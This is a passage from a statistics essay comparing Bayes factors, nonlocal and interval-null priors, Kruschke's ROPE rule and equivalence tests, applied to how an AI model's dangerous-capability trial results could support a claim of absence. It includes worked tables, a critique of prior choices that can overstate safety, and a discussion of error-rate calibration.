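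Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, calculate how many people a two-group study needs for a 95% chance of a Bayes factor of at least 6 in favour of the true hypothesis. Their local prior is normal with a standard deviation of 0.71, and their moment prior has its peaks at a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. With the local prior, the study needs 6,691 people per group if the null hypothesis is true, but only 153 if the true difference is 0.5.

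For the moment prior, Pawel and Held's formula gives 499 people per group if the null hypothesis is true and 151 if the difference is 0.5. They report 997 and 302 per group, which are twice as large, as they would be if they counted both groups together. The published figures would mean that getting faster evidence for the null doubles the number of people needed to detect a medium effect. On the corrected figures, the moment prior needs less than a tenth as many people to support a true null hypothesis and no more people to detect a medium effect.

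The moment prior requires a larger sample when the true effect is small. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, the same formulas give about 1,300 people per group with the moment prior and about 1,100 with the local one. For a safety study, the more serious drawback is the risk of wrongly supporting the null hypothesis. The table shows how often a study with 499 people per group would produce a BF01 above 6.

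| True difference, in standard deviations | Local normal prior | Moment prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 12% |
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Both tests work well for the medium effect. But if the true difference is 0.1 standard deviations, the moment prior leads to substantial evidence for "no effect" in about two studies out of three, twice as often as the local prior. If only 1% of people complete a dangerous task unaided, a difference of that size means the model doubles their success rate.

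### 300 failures with a nonlocal prior

Counts of successes allow the same choice between priors. For the invented model that failed all 300 attempts, the Beta(1, 99) prior has an average success rate of 1% and is local, because its density is highest at zero. The Beta(2, 198) prior also has an average of 1%, but its density is

$$p(\theta) = 39{,}402\;\theta\,(1-\theta)^{197}$$

This is zero at θ = 0 and peaks at about 0.5%. Averaging the chance of *n* straight failures over a Beta(2, *b*) prior and dividing the result into 1 gives

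$$\text{BF}_{01} = \frac{(b+n)(b+n+1)}{b(b+1)}$$

For *b* = 198 and *n* = 300, this is (498 × 499) / (198 × 199), or 6.3. The local prior gives 4.0. The table also includes an even narrower prior and the limiting case, an alternative in which the success rate is exactly 1%.

| Alternative, average rate 1% | Peak | BF01 after 20 failures | BF01 after 300 failures | BF01 after 3,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
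| Beta(1, 99) | 0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 31 |
| Beta(2, 198) | 0.5% | 1.2 | 6.3 | 260 |
| Beta(10, 990) | 0.9% | 1.2 | 14 | 1.1 million |
| Exactly 1% | 1% | 1.2 | 20 | 12 trillion |

After 20 failures, all four alternatives give the same answer, because 20 attempts are too few to tell a rate of 1% from zero. A nonlocal prior helps only once the data can exclude rates near its peak. From then on, the evidence grows with the square of the number of attempts instead of in proportion to it. To reach 20 to 1 in favor of the null, a tester needs 690 attempts without a success under the Beta(2, 198) prior and 1,881 under the Beta(1, 99) prior.

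The table also shows that the Bayes factor depends heavily on the shape of the prior, not only its average. After 3,000 failures, two analysts who both expect a capable model to succeed 1% of the time could report Bayes factors for the null of 31 to 1 and 1.1 million to 1. They disagree about how far below 1% a capable model's rate might be, and the 3,000 failures do little to settle this because they are almost as likely at very low rates as at zero.

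### Bayes factor functions

A nonlocal prior has a peak away from zero, so the analyst can specify it by the effect she considers most likely if the capability is present. Johnson, Pramanik and Shudde (2023), in *Bayes factor functions for reporting outcomes of hypothesis tests*, avoid committing to one prior by moving the peak across all the effect sizes a reader might care about and plotting the Bayes factor at each one. The resulting curve is called a Bayes factor function.

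In their first example, 100 measurements give a *z* of 2, which is just significant at the 5% level. The evidence against zero is at most 2.9 to 1, which occurs when the prior peaks at an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The data favour zero if the prior peaks above 0.4, and by more than 5 to 1 if it peaks above 0.8. As the peak approaches zero, the Bayes factor approaches 1, because the two hypotheses become indistinguishable.

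A single Bayes factor can hide strong evidence against any effect of practical size, as it does in a study of 707 stomach-cancer patients. The study tested whether the site of the cancer is related to the patient's blood type, and the p-value was 0.049. Three earlier Bayesian analyses had each found about 3 to 1 in favour of a relation. The Bayes factor function has nearly the same maximum, 3.07, but reaches it at an effect size of only 0.035. The data favour no relation over alternatives that peak above 0.068, and favour it by more than 400 to 1 over an effect of 0.2, which researchers usually call small.

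Johnson and colleagues also combine studies by multiplying their Bayes factor functions point by point. They apply this to a psychology experiment with 85 students and a repeat with 140. The first result was significant (p = 0.021) and the second was not (p = 0.14). Together, the studies favour an effect by at most 5.75 to 1, when the prior peaks at 0.14, and give no support to alternatives that peak above 0.31. Multiplying is valid here because the priors for both studies peak at the same effect size, and each study's true effect is assumed to vary independently around it. Johnson warns in the 2025 paper on Bayes factor functions that multiplying Bayes factors from studies with unrelated priors can mislead.

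Later work lets analysts choose the width of the prior as well as its peak. Datta, Shudde and Johnson (2023), in *Bayes Factors Based on Test Statistics and Non-Local Moment Prior Densities*, replace the θ² in the moment prior with a higher even power, θ^(2*r*). The prior then clusters more tightly around its peaks, and evidence for a true null hypothesis grows as *n*^(*r* + 1/2). As *r* increases, the alternative approaches a single stated effect. They estimate *r* from 20 repeats of the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the colour a word is printed in if the word names a different colour. The estimate was about 10, which suggests the effect was fairly consistent across laboratories. Testers could similarly estimate the width from earlier AI models, if they had comparable results for enough of them.

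The 2025 paper builds the functions from inverse-moment priors instead. It compares priors by assuming even prior odds and calculating the average posterior probability of the true hypothesis. The nonlocal priors do clearly better than normal and Cauchy priors if the expected effect is large relative to the standard error, for example half a standard deviation with 100 measurements. If the prior lies close to zero, none of these priors gives convincing evidence for the true hypothesis. *Bayes factor functions for testing partial correlation coefficients* (2025) extends the moment-prior version to correlations between two variables after accounting for others.

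### Does the peak work like a margin?

Critics can object that a nonlocal prior implicitly reintroduces a margin. An effect well below the prior's peak is closer to zero than to anything the alternative predicts, so the Bayes factor counts it as support for the null hypothesis even if it is real. In the earlier table with 99 measurements, the moment prior peaks 0.82 standard deviations from zero. An observed effect of 0.2 standard deviations is significant at the 5% level, but the Bayes factor favors zero by 5.8 to 1.

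Johnson's 2013 comparison includes the extreme case of a test with a single measurement. His method chooses the alternative that makes strong evidence against the null hypothesis as likely as possible, and this alternative depends on the sample size. With one measurement, it is an effect of 2.8 standard deviations in either direction, so an observation of 0.2 favours zero by about 44 to 1. Johnson replies that nobody would run so small an experiment unless they expected an enormous effect, and that the observation is strong evidence for zero over such an effect. He is right about that comparison, but a company could run a tiny test for other reasons, such as wanting to report that its model is safe.

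The recommended default for inverse-moment priors has a similar weakness. Johnson's 2025 paper suggests ν = 9 because, with the peak at half a standard deviation, this puts about 90% of the prior between 0.2 and 0.8, the range from small to large effects in psychology. Almost all of the rest lies above 0.8, and less than a billionth lies below 0.2. If 1% of people complete a dangerous task unaided, a model that doubles their success rate has an effect below 0.2, so an analyst who uses this default has practically ruled out such a model before seeing any data.

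In the invented example, a model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 74% chance of failing 3,000 times in a row. The Beta(2, 198) prior would then give a Bayes factor of 260 to 1 in favour of a rate of exactly zero. But those failures favour zero over a rate of 1 in 10,000 by only 1.35 to 1. Nearly all of the 260 is evidence against rates near the prior's peak. An attacker who can make 10,000 attempts with this model should still expect one success.

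The peak differs from a margin in two ways. First, with a fixed peak, the range of observed effects that favour zero shrinks as data accumulate. For a moment prior with peaks at 0.5 standard deviations, an observed effect favours zero if it is below about 0.22 with 100 measurements, 0.10 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 10,000. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 would still treat effects of 0.4 as negligible, however precisely they were measured. The second difference favours the equivalence test, which caps the rate of false claims when the true effect is at the margin. A nonlocal prior provides no such cap for true effects at or below its peak.

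Supporters mainly reply that the analyst states the peak openly and can vary it. In the invented example, a Beta(2, *b*) prior peaks at 1/*b*, so the formula above gives the Bayes factor function.

| Success rate at the prior's peak | BF01 after 300 failures | BF01 after 3,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.7 | 16 |
| 0.5% | 6.2 | 255 |
| 1% | 16 | 952 |
| 5% | 245 | 21,700 |

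Someone worried about rates of 1 in 1,000 can see from the full curve that 300 failures provide almost no evidence against them and that 3,000 provide a good deal. The reply succeeds in this respect, because the curve shows everything that a stated margin would.

It works less well when a report quotes a single point. In the normal case, making a wide local prior ten times wider multiplies the evidence from a null result by about 10. The same change to a moment prior multiplies it by about 1,000. The moment prior therefore worsens Bartlett's problem with wide priors and increases the temptation to expect only large effects.

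The Active Site trial shows how easily the choice of prior can change the verdict. With the same normal approximation as before and a one-sided moment prior on the logarithm of the uplift ratio, BF01 is 1.6 if the prior peaks at a ratio of 1.5, 2.7 at a ratio of 2, 5.8 at 3 and 13 at 5. Half-normal priors scaled to the same ratios give 1.4, 1.8, 2.5 and 3.4. If the peak is at 2.15, the ratio the investigators had planned for, the moment prior gives 3.1, just above the conventional threshold for substantial evidence, whereas the half-normal prior gave about 2. A company could therefore report substantial evidence of absence from a trial that could not exclude a doubling, just by choosing the moment prior. A regulator who accepts a single Bayes factor should fix both the shape of the prior and its peak before the trial begins.

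## Bayes factors for a negligible range

A Bayes factor can test the same claim as an equivalence test if its null hypothesis is a range of negligible effects instead of exactly zero. Evidence for a true null hypothesis then grows exponentially with sample size, even without a nonlocal prior. The drawback is that the analyst has to choose both a margin and a prior.

### Replacing zero with a range

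In *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses*, Morey and Rouder (2011) proposed Bayes factors for psychology in which the null hypothesis covers a small interval of negligible effects around zero. They were worried that, with enough data, a test of whether an effect is exactly zero would reject useful theories. A theory that two groups do not differ, for example, may be right for every practical purpose even though some trivial cause makes them differ slightly.

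*Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* (Kelter, 2021) suggests a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, half of what psychologists call a small effect. A model that doubles a 1% success rate has an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, so a safety study would need to base its margin on the harm instead.

Some supporters of Bayes factors prefer to keep the point null. Kelter quotes the psychologist Don van Ravenzwaaij and his colleagues, who argue that a Bayes factor can measure evidence for an effect of exactly zero, so "no arbitrary band needs to be established". They also object that an interval estimate can lie entirely inside the margin and still exclude zero. Kelter answers that this is a problem only if differences between effects inside the margin matter, in which case the margin is too wide. Kelter also points out that evidence for zero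 is not the same as evidence for a range.

If the model in the invented example succeeds once in 300 attempts instead of never, BF01 for the point null is zero. BF01 for the interval null, a rate below 1%, is 5.8 under a Beta(1, 99) prior, so the data still favour that null. Kelter has the better argument for safety claims, because an attacker gains very little from a model that succeeds once in a million attempts, even though its success rate is not zero.

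### Posterior odds divided by prior odds

A Bayes factor is the number by which the data multiply the prior odds. If the null hypothesis covers every effect inside the margin and the alternative covers every effect outside it, then "the null hypothesis is true" and "the effect is inside the margin" mean the same thing. The analyst can therefore calculate both odds from a single prior over all effect sizes:

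$$\text{BF}_{01} = \frac{\Pr(\text{inside} \mid \text{data}) \,/\, \Pr(\text{outside} \mid \text{data})}{\Pr(\text{inside}) \,/\, \Pr(\text{outside})}$$

Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, prove this identity and use it to simplify the computation. Calculating a marginal likelihood often requires special software, but standard Bayesian programs can draw random effect sizes from the posterior distribution. The analyst then counts how many draws fall inside the margin. If 9,000 out of 10,000 do, the posterior odds are 9 to 1. If the prior put 60% of its weight inside the margin, the prior odds were 1.5 to 1, so BF01 is 9/1.5 = 6.

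The analyst can also specify a separate prior for each hypothesis and combine them with any weights, because the weights cancel out of the Bayes factor. Choosing the weights helps when the evidence is strong. If the posterior probability of an effect outside the margin is two in a million, 10,000 posterior draws will almost certainly include none, and the estimated Bayes factor will be infinite. Giving the alternative more prior weight produces enough draws outside the margin to estimate the Bayes factor.

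### Hypotheses that overlap

Morey and Rouder also proposed a version with overlapping hypotheses. The null hypothesis is a narrow Cauchy distribution and the alternative is one ten times as wide, both centred on zero. This null hypothesis is a peri-null, and the evidence for it has an upper limit.

As the sample grows, BF01 approaches the ratio of the two priors' densities at the true effect. The table gives this limit for Cauchy scales of 0.1 and 1.

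| True effect, in standard deviations | Limit of BF01 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.32 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 |

The Bayes factor will never exceed about 10 to 1 in either direction, however much data the analyst collects. Kelter points out that even someone who knew the true effect exactly could not say for certain which hypothesis was true, since both allow every effect size. A narrow scale of 0.1 is also not equivalent to a margin of 0.1, because the evidence favours the null hypothesis for true effects up to 0.32. The overlapping version is therefore a poor basis for a safety claim, so the rest of this section uses hypotheses that do not overlap.

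### What happens as the data accumulate

The behaviour of BF01 in large samples depends on where the true effect lies:

- If it is inside the margin, BF01 grows without limit.
- If it is outside, BF01 falls towards zero.
- If it is exactly on the margin, BF01 keeps varying from study to study and never settles.

(Kelter's article prints the first two limits the wrong way round.)

When the true success rate is inside the margin, the Bayes factor in favor of the null (BF01) grows exponentially with the number of trials. With a Beta(1, 99) prior and a margin of 1%, BF01 is 32 after 300 failures in a row and about 20 trillion after 3,000. If the null is instead a rate of exactly zero, the same prior gives only 4 and 31, because the alternative then includes rates just above zero. When the null covers all rates up to 1%, the alternative includes only higher rates, which have practically no chance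 of producing 3,000 failures in a row.

The evidence grows more slowly if the true rate is close to the margin. A model with a true rate of 0.5% will typically succeed about 15 times in 3,000 attempts. This gives a BF01 of about 500, which is still strong evidence but far below 20 trillion.

The hardest case for a safety test is a true rate exactly on the margin. In a large enough study, the estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side, so the posterior odds are typically around 1. Dividing them by the prior odds gives the Bayes factor. With a uniform prior over all success rates and a margin of 1%, the prior odds of a negligible rate are 1 to 99, so the typical BF01 is about 99 in favour of a negligible rate.

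The problem already appears with 300 attempts. Suppose the model succeeds four times, an observed rate of 1.3%. Under the uniform prior, BF01 is still 23 in favour of a rate below 1%, although the posterior probability of such a rate is only 19%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce four or fewer successes, and so a BF01 above 20, in 82% of tests. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, four successes give a Bayes factor of about 3 against a rate below 1%.

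Liao, Midya and Berg (2021), in *Connecting and Contrasting the Bayes Factor and a Modified ROPE Procedure*, warn that Bayes factors can be severely biased when the true effect is on the margin. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint* recommends Bayes factors partly because they give more balanced decisions there than equivalence tests do. But every claim of absence is false at the margin, so a safety regulator does not want balanced decisions there.

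### 300 failures and a margin of 1%

With a Beta(1, *b*) prior, the probability that the success rate is above 1% is 0.99 to the power of *b*. After 300 failures, the posterior is Beta(1, *b* + 300), and the probability is 0.99 to the power of *b* + 300. Applying the identity gives these results:

| Prior over all success rates | Probability of a rate below 1%, before the test | The same probability after 300 failures | BF01 |
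|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), average 50% | 1% | 95.1% | 1,940 |
| Beta(1, 99), average 1% | 63% | 98.2% | 32 |
| Beta(1, 999), average 0.1% | 99.996% | 99.9998% | 20.4 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. The analyst with the uniform prior reports by far the strongest evidence for a negligible rate but is the least sure of it. She began by thinking a rate below 1% was very unlikely, and the data changed her mind almost completely. The analyst with the Beta(1, 999) prior was nearly certain of a negligible rate from the start, so the data could add little to her confidence.

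The 300 failures multiply the probability of a rate above 1% by 0.99^300, or 0.049, whatever the value of *b*. Only the change in the probability of a rate below 1% differs between the priors. For this family of priors, the identity therefore becomes

$$\text{BF}_{01} = \frac{1}{0.99^{300}} \times \frac{\text{posterior probability of a rate below 1\%}}{\text{prior probability of a rate below 1\%}}$$

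The first factor is 20.4. The second is about 95 under the uniform prior, 1.6 under Beta(1, 99) and almost exactly 1 under Beta(1, 999).

Since 0.049 is also the p-value of the equivalence test, the Bayes factor approaches 1 divided by that p-value as *b* increases. A large *b* concentrates the prior near zero. Nearly all the weight within the null hypothesis is then on rates so low that 300 failures are almost certain, while nearly all the weight within the alternative is just above 1%, since higher rates are even less plausible. The analyst is therefore comparing a rate of about zero with a rate of about 1%, and the data are 20.4 times as probable under the first.

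BF01 can't fall below 20.4 in this family, but it can with other priors. If the analyst spreads the null hypothesis evenly over rates from 0 to 1% and takes a rate of exactly 1% as the alternative, BF01 is about 6.4. This is because 300 failures are nearly as unlikely under some of the rates in her null hypothesis, such as 0.9%, as under the alternative. An analyst who uses an interval null therefore has to specify a prior inside the margin as well as outside it.

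As with the point null, a tiny test can give a high Bayes factor. Under the uniform prior, 20 failures give a BF01 of 23 for a rate below 1%, but raise the probability of such a rate only from 1% to 19%.

### The margin and the prior together

The next table shows BF01 after 300 failures for several margins, with the equivalence test's result in the last column.

| Margin | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(1, 999) | 1 divided by the equivalence p-value |
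|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point null) | 301 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 351 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 701 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 1,940 | 32 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 2% | 21,400 | 496 | 429 | 429 |

As the margin shrinks, BF01 approaches its value for the point null. Under the two narrower priors, widening the margin from 0.5% to 2% raises BF01 far more than switching between those priors does. Under the uniform prior, BF01 is large even at the smallest margin, because that prior puts most of its probability on high success rates.

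Real data can show the same sensitivity to the margin. Liao and colleagues reanalysed 22 trials of beta-blockers, drugs given to patients after a heart attack. They measured the effect on deaths as the logarithm of an odds ratio and tried three margins:

- With a margin of 0.1, the data favoured a non-negligible effect by 35.6 to 1.
- With a margin of 0.2, they favoured it by 4.4 to 1.
- With a margin of 0.3, they favoured a negligible effect by about 2.4 to 1.

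The margins correspond to changes of roughly 11%, 22% and 35% in the odds of dying. Part of the shift comes from the prior under the alternative, which Liao and colleagues widened in proportion to the margin. But a reader who saw only the last result could not tell how strong the evidence was for a smaller effect that still matters.

The Active Site trial shows how the prior can matter when the margin is fixed. This calculation sets the margin at an uplift ratio of 2 and uses the same normal approximation as before, with a half-normal prior on the logarithm of the ratio. Scaling the prior to 2.15, the ratio the investigators had planned for, gives a BF01 of 4.2 and an 88% posterior probability that the ratio is below 2. Scaling it to a ratio of 20 raises BF01 to 17 but lowers the probability to 79%. By Jeffreys' convention, the first Bayes factor is substantial evidence for a negligible effect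 and the second is strong, but the trial failed the equivalence test at this margin.

Kelter suggests choosing the margin by simulation, so that a study of the planned size has acceptable error rates and power. This shows researchers how a given margin affects those rates, but a margin chosen this way, like any margin fitted to the sample size, is not based on how much harm an effect could do. In Kelter's simulations, a Type I error is a false alarm when the true effect is zero, but a safety regulator cares more about the opposite mistake, a false claim of absence.

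### Kruschke's region of practical equivalence

The psychologist John Kruschke uses a margin and a prior but no Bayes factor. He calls the range inside the margin the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. The analyst finds the 95% highest-density interval, the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability. She accepts the null hypothesis if the whole interval is inside the region and rejects it if the whole interval is outside. Otherwise she remains undecided.

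After 300 failures, the posterior density is highest at zero under all three Beta priors, so the interval starts there. It ends at 0.99% under Beta(1, 1), 0.75% under Beta(1, 99) and 0.23% under Beta(1, 999), so all three analysts accept that the rate is below 1%. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the upper end of the interval is almost identical to the 95% upper confidence bound. After only 20 failures, the interval under this prior would extend to 13.3%, and the analyst using it would be undecided, even though her Bayes factor would be 23.

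Liao and colleagues connect this rule to the Bayes factor by splitting Kruschke's prior at the margin. The part inside becomes the prior under the null hypothesis, and the part outside becomes the prior under the alternative. The prior odds are the ratio of the original prior's probabilities in the two parts. Kruschke's rule uses only the posterior distribution, whereas the Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by these prior odds.

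They also recommend a modified rule, which accepts the null hypothesis if the posterior probability that the effect lies inside the margin is above 95%. This probability must be at least 95% if a 95% interval lies inside the margin. Reporting the probability is also more informative than reporting "undecided", which could mean 94% or 50%.

Kruschke and others consider the ROPE rule less sensitive to the prior than a Bayes factor. Liao and colleagues attribute this to two offsetting effects of widening the prior: it raises BF01, as Bartlett pointed out, but lowers the prior odds of an effect inside the margin. In the invented example, replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1, 0.01), which favours rates near 100%, raises BF01 from 1,940 to about 193,000 but leaves the posterior probability of a rate below 1% at 95.1%.

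This protects against priors that are too wide but not against ones that are too narrow. The Beta(1, 999) prior gives a 95% interval from 0 to 0.30% before the model has made any attempts. A company that adopted this prior could accept the null hypothesis under Kruschke's rule without running a test. The Bayes factor would then be exactly 1, which means no evidence either way. In simulations of two-group studies, Kelter found that the choice of prior affects the two kinds of test in opposite directions.

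A regulator could require both a BF01 of at least 20 and a posterior probability of at least 95% that the model's success rate is below the margin. With a margin of 1%, a company could meet the first requirement after 20 consecutive failures by using a uniform prior, or the second before any testing by using a narrow prior. With a Beta(1, *b*) prior, it could meet both only if the model failed at least 232 times in a row. The equivalence test requires 299 consecutive failures but no prior.

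### Clinical designs and software

In *Employing Bayes Factors in Clinical Trials*, Tasoulas (2021) compares local and nonlocal priors in equivalence and non-inferiority designs. Tasoulas introduces the nonlocal priors for point nulls but also illustrates an interval null with a nonlocal alternative. This combination needs particular care in a safety test because, if the alternative's density falls to zero at the margin, effects just outside the margin count more readily as negligible.

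Linde and van Ravenzwaaij (2019) present *baymedr*, a free package for the statistical language R that calculates Bayes factors for equivalence, non-inferiority and superiority designs. Users can enter either the raw data or only the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes, so they can reanalyse published trials. The package assumes normally distributed measurements, so it does not suit counts of rare successes like those in the invented example.

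The package's equivalence test uses exactly zero as the null hypothesis unless the user enters a range. A tester who forgets to set the range will therefore get evidence about whether the effect is exactly zero rather than whether it is negligible. The package uses the same default Cauchy prior as other Bayes factor software. Linde and van Ravenzwaaij recommend using earlier studies to choose the prior's scale where possible, or reporting the smallest and largest Bayes factors over a range of scales.

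The worked example compares 205 medical trainees on flexible working hours with 193 on standard hours. Average sleepiness on a nine-point scale was 4.8 with flexible hours and 4.7 with standard hours. The margin was 1 point, slightly more than one standard deviation. The package gave a Bayes factor of 4.4 billion in favour of the claim that flexible hours did not make trainees sleepier by more than this margin. With a margin of 0.3 points and the default prior centred on zero, a normal approximation gives a Bayes factor of only about 35 for the same data.

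## Whether the methods disagree once their error rates are matched

The Active Site trial failed the equivalence test with a margin of 2 on the uplift ratio, although Bayes factors for the same margin favoured a negligible effect. Either the Bayes factor uses the data more efficiently or it requires less evidence. Statisticians have used simulations to find out which, because in a simulation they know the true effect and can count how often each method is wrong.

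### A simulation that favoured the Bayes factor

In *Decisions about equivalence*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2021) compared TOST, Kruschke's rule and the Bayes factor for an interval null. They examined two-group studies with 50, 100, 250 or 500 people per group, margins of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations, and true differences from 0 to 0.5. They gave the Bayesian methods Cauchy priors of three widths and treated a Bayes factor above 3, or above 10 in a stricter version, as a finding of equivalence.

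In the smaller studies, TOST and Kruschke's rule never found equivalence. Even with margins of 0.2 or 0.3, they generally needed more than 250 people per group to be useful. The Bayes factor could find equivalence in much smaller studies, so Linde and colleagues recommended it, especially to researchers who can't recruit many people. Their summary on Bayesian Spectacles adds that the Bayes factor produced more false claims of equivalence.

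A normal approximation shows how large both differences are for 50 people per group, a margin of 0.2 and the middle prior width.

| Rule | Claims equivalence if the true difference is 0 | Claims equivalence if the true difference is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| TOST at the 5% level | 0% | 0% |
| Bayes factor above 10 | 32% | 20% |
| Bayes factor above 3 | 84% | 65% |

Every claim in the last column is false. With a threshold of 3, the Bayes factor usually leads to the correct conclusion when the true difference is zero, but it also leads to a false claim of a negligible difference in most studies where the true difference is at the margin. The data from a study this small can barely distinguish the two cases, and the lenient threshold makes this easy to miss.

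### Giving every method the same error rate

Campbell and Gustafson suspected that the Bayes factor had performed better only because it was allowed more false findings of equivalence. They reran the study with 1,836 combinations of true difference, group size, margin and prior width, and simulated 25,000 datasets for each. This time they adjusted both Bayesian methods until each found equivalence in exactly 5% of studies when the true difference equaled the margin. For the Bayes factor they changed the threshold, and for Kruschke's rule they changed how much posterior probability the interval has to contain. They repeated this with an error rate of 50%, because Linde and colleagues had suggested that a method should find equivalence about half the time when the true difference equals the margin.

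When error rates were matched, the two Bayesian methods and Romano's optimal test led to a finding of equivalence almost equally often in every scenario. TOST did so less often only when the study or the margin was small. In the example with 50 people per group, matching the error rates requires raising the Bayes factor's threshold to about 11.6, and the highest value a study of that size can produce is about 11.8. The chance of finding equivalence when the true difference is zero then drops from 84% to 8%, which is also the power of the optimal test.

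The methods agree because both use the sample size, the margin, the scatter in the data and the observed difference. When the first three are fixed, a smaller observed difference always gives a smaller p-value and a larger Bayes factor in favour of equivalence. A threshold on either is therefore a cutoff on the observed difference, and two methods with the same error rate must have nearly the same cutoff.

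The width of the prior made no visible difference to the calibrated results, but it strongly affected the Bayes factor threshold needed for a 5% error rate. That threshold ranged from 4.0 to 196.2 and was higher for wider priors and larger samples.

A short calculation shows roughly where these thresholds come from. In a large study, the posterior probability that the effect lies beyond the margin is about equal to the p-value of the margin test. A p-value of 5% therefore corresponds to posterior odds of about 19 to 1 in favour of a negligible effect. Since the Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds,

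$$\text{threshold for a 5\% error rate} \approx \frac{19}{\text{prior odds of a negligible effect}}$$

With a margin of 0.3 and the middle prior width, the prior odds are about 0.34, so the threshold should be about 55. For 100 people per group, Campbell and Gustafson's simulation gave a threshold of 58.1. A wider prior puts less weight inside the margin, which lowers the prior odds and raises the threshold.

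The same thing happens when a model attempts a dangerous task 300 times and the margin is a success rate of 1%. The last two columns show how often a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass.

| Prior | BF01 after no successes | BF01 after one success | Passes with a threshold of 3 | Passes with a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1,940 | 406 | 97% | 82% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 32 | 5.8 | 20% | 4.9% |
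| Beta(1, 999) | 20.4 | 1.4 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

To keep the rate of false claims at 4.9%, an analyst with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), needs a Bayes factor threshold between 406 and 1,940. An analyst with the Beta(1, 99) prior needs one between 5.8 and 32. With thresholds set this way, all three analysts reach the same decisions as the equivalence test: they claim absence if all 300 attempts fail and withhold the claim if even one succeeds.

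Campbell and Gustafson warn against using any method whose error rates are unknown. Their example is magnitude-based inference, which became popular in sports medicine and, in their view, led many researchers to wrong conclusions before statisticians worked out its statistical properties.

### Do researchers calibrate?

Linde and colleagues replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024) that the calibrated results have little bearing on how researchers use these methods. They had compared the methods at their typical thresholds because researchers use those. This describes practice fairly. A psychologist who has read that a Bayes factor above 3 is substantial evidence is unlikely to first run a simulation that would show she needs a threshold of 58.

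But researchers who use the typical thresholds also get the error rates that come with them. Campbell and Gustafson point out that, with a margin of 0.1, the rate of false claims in Linde and colleagues' own simulations could exceed 60% at both thresholds. (Kruschke's rule errs toward caution, since its usual 95% interval keeps the rate well below 5%.) The reply is a reason to doubt that researchers will calibrate on their own, but it doesn't justify a safety regulator accepting an uncalibrated Bayes factor of 3.

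A deeper objection is that calibrating a Bayes factor removes the reason to use one. This objection arose in an earlier dispute about point nulls, after Herbert Hoijtink and two colleagues suggested choosing the prior's width to give good error rates. In *Calibrated Bayes Factors Should Not Be Used*, Morey, Wagenmakers and Rouder (2016) replied that this method amounts to a simple significance test and that the resulting Bayes factors can't be interpreted.

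Hoijtink, van Kooten and Hulsker defended their suggestion by showing how often a Bayes factor with an uncalibrated prior can favour the wrong hypothesis. They took a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which researchers had often used, and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The Bayes factor then correctly favours an effect over zero only about 45% of the time with 100 measurements, and only about 25% of the time with 36. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.125 instead, the Bayes factor with 100 measurements favours the right hypothesis about 78% of the time, whether the true effect is 0 or 0.2.

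Morey, Wagenmakers and Rouder reasonably object to choosing priors this way, because a prior is supposed to describe what a capable model would look like, and one picked for its error rates no longer does. Campbell and Gustafson's calibration avoids this problem because it changes only the threshold. The analyst can still report a Bayes factor of 32 as a measure of how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other, and decide separately whether it meets the calibrated threshold.

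Regulators of clinical trials require control of long-run error rates, and Tasoulas names this as a major reason why Bayes factors have been unpopular in medicine. Tasoulas also shows that Bayes factors can be adapted to meet this requirement. A regulator of AI models could impose it too.

### Allowing an undecided verdict

TOST has only two outcomes, a claim of equivalence or no claim. Bayes factors and Kruschke's rule can also support the opposite claim, that the effect is not negligible, or leave the question open. Linde and colleagues merged the opposite claim and the open question into one outcome to make the methods comparable. Göppert, Meyen and Franz repeated the simulations with all three outcomes in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*. They also added a frequentist version of Kruschke's rule, which uses a confidence interval instead of a posterior interval.

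Göppert and colleagues again found that the Bayes factor had the most power to detect equivalence at the usual thresholds, and that the other methods could match it with different thresholds. But the Bayes factor was undecided more often when the two conditions differed than when they were equivalent, and overall it was biased towards equivalence. Changing its thresholds symmetrically, for example from 3 and 1/3 to 10 and 1/10, did not remove this bias.

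*Comparing hypothesis tests using regions of support* (2024) proposes making such a bias visible by working out the most likely verdict for each true effect. *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Tests Using Regions of Decision* repeats the finding and suggests that the two interval rules might be preferable. The next table shows the most likely verdict for each true effect with 300 attempts and a margin of 1%. It uses Bayes factor thresholds of 3 and 1/3 and a 90% confidence interval.

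| Rule | "Negligible" is the most likely verdict | "Undecided" is the most likely verdict | "Not negligible" is the most likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | true rate below 0.23% | 0.23% to 2.2% | above 2.2% |
| Bayes factor, Beta(1, 99) | below 0.6% | 0.6% to 1.5% | above 1.5% |
| Bayes factor, Beta(1, 1) | below 2.5% | never | above 2.5% |

Under the uniform prior, a model with a true rate of 2%, twice the margin, would get the verdict "negligible" in 61% of tests. The interval rule would give that verdict 0.2% of the time and would usually be inconclusive.

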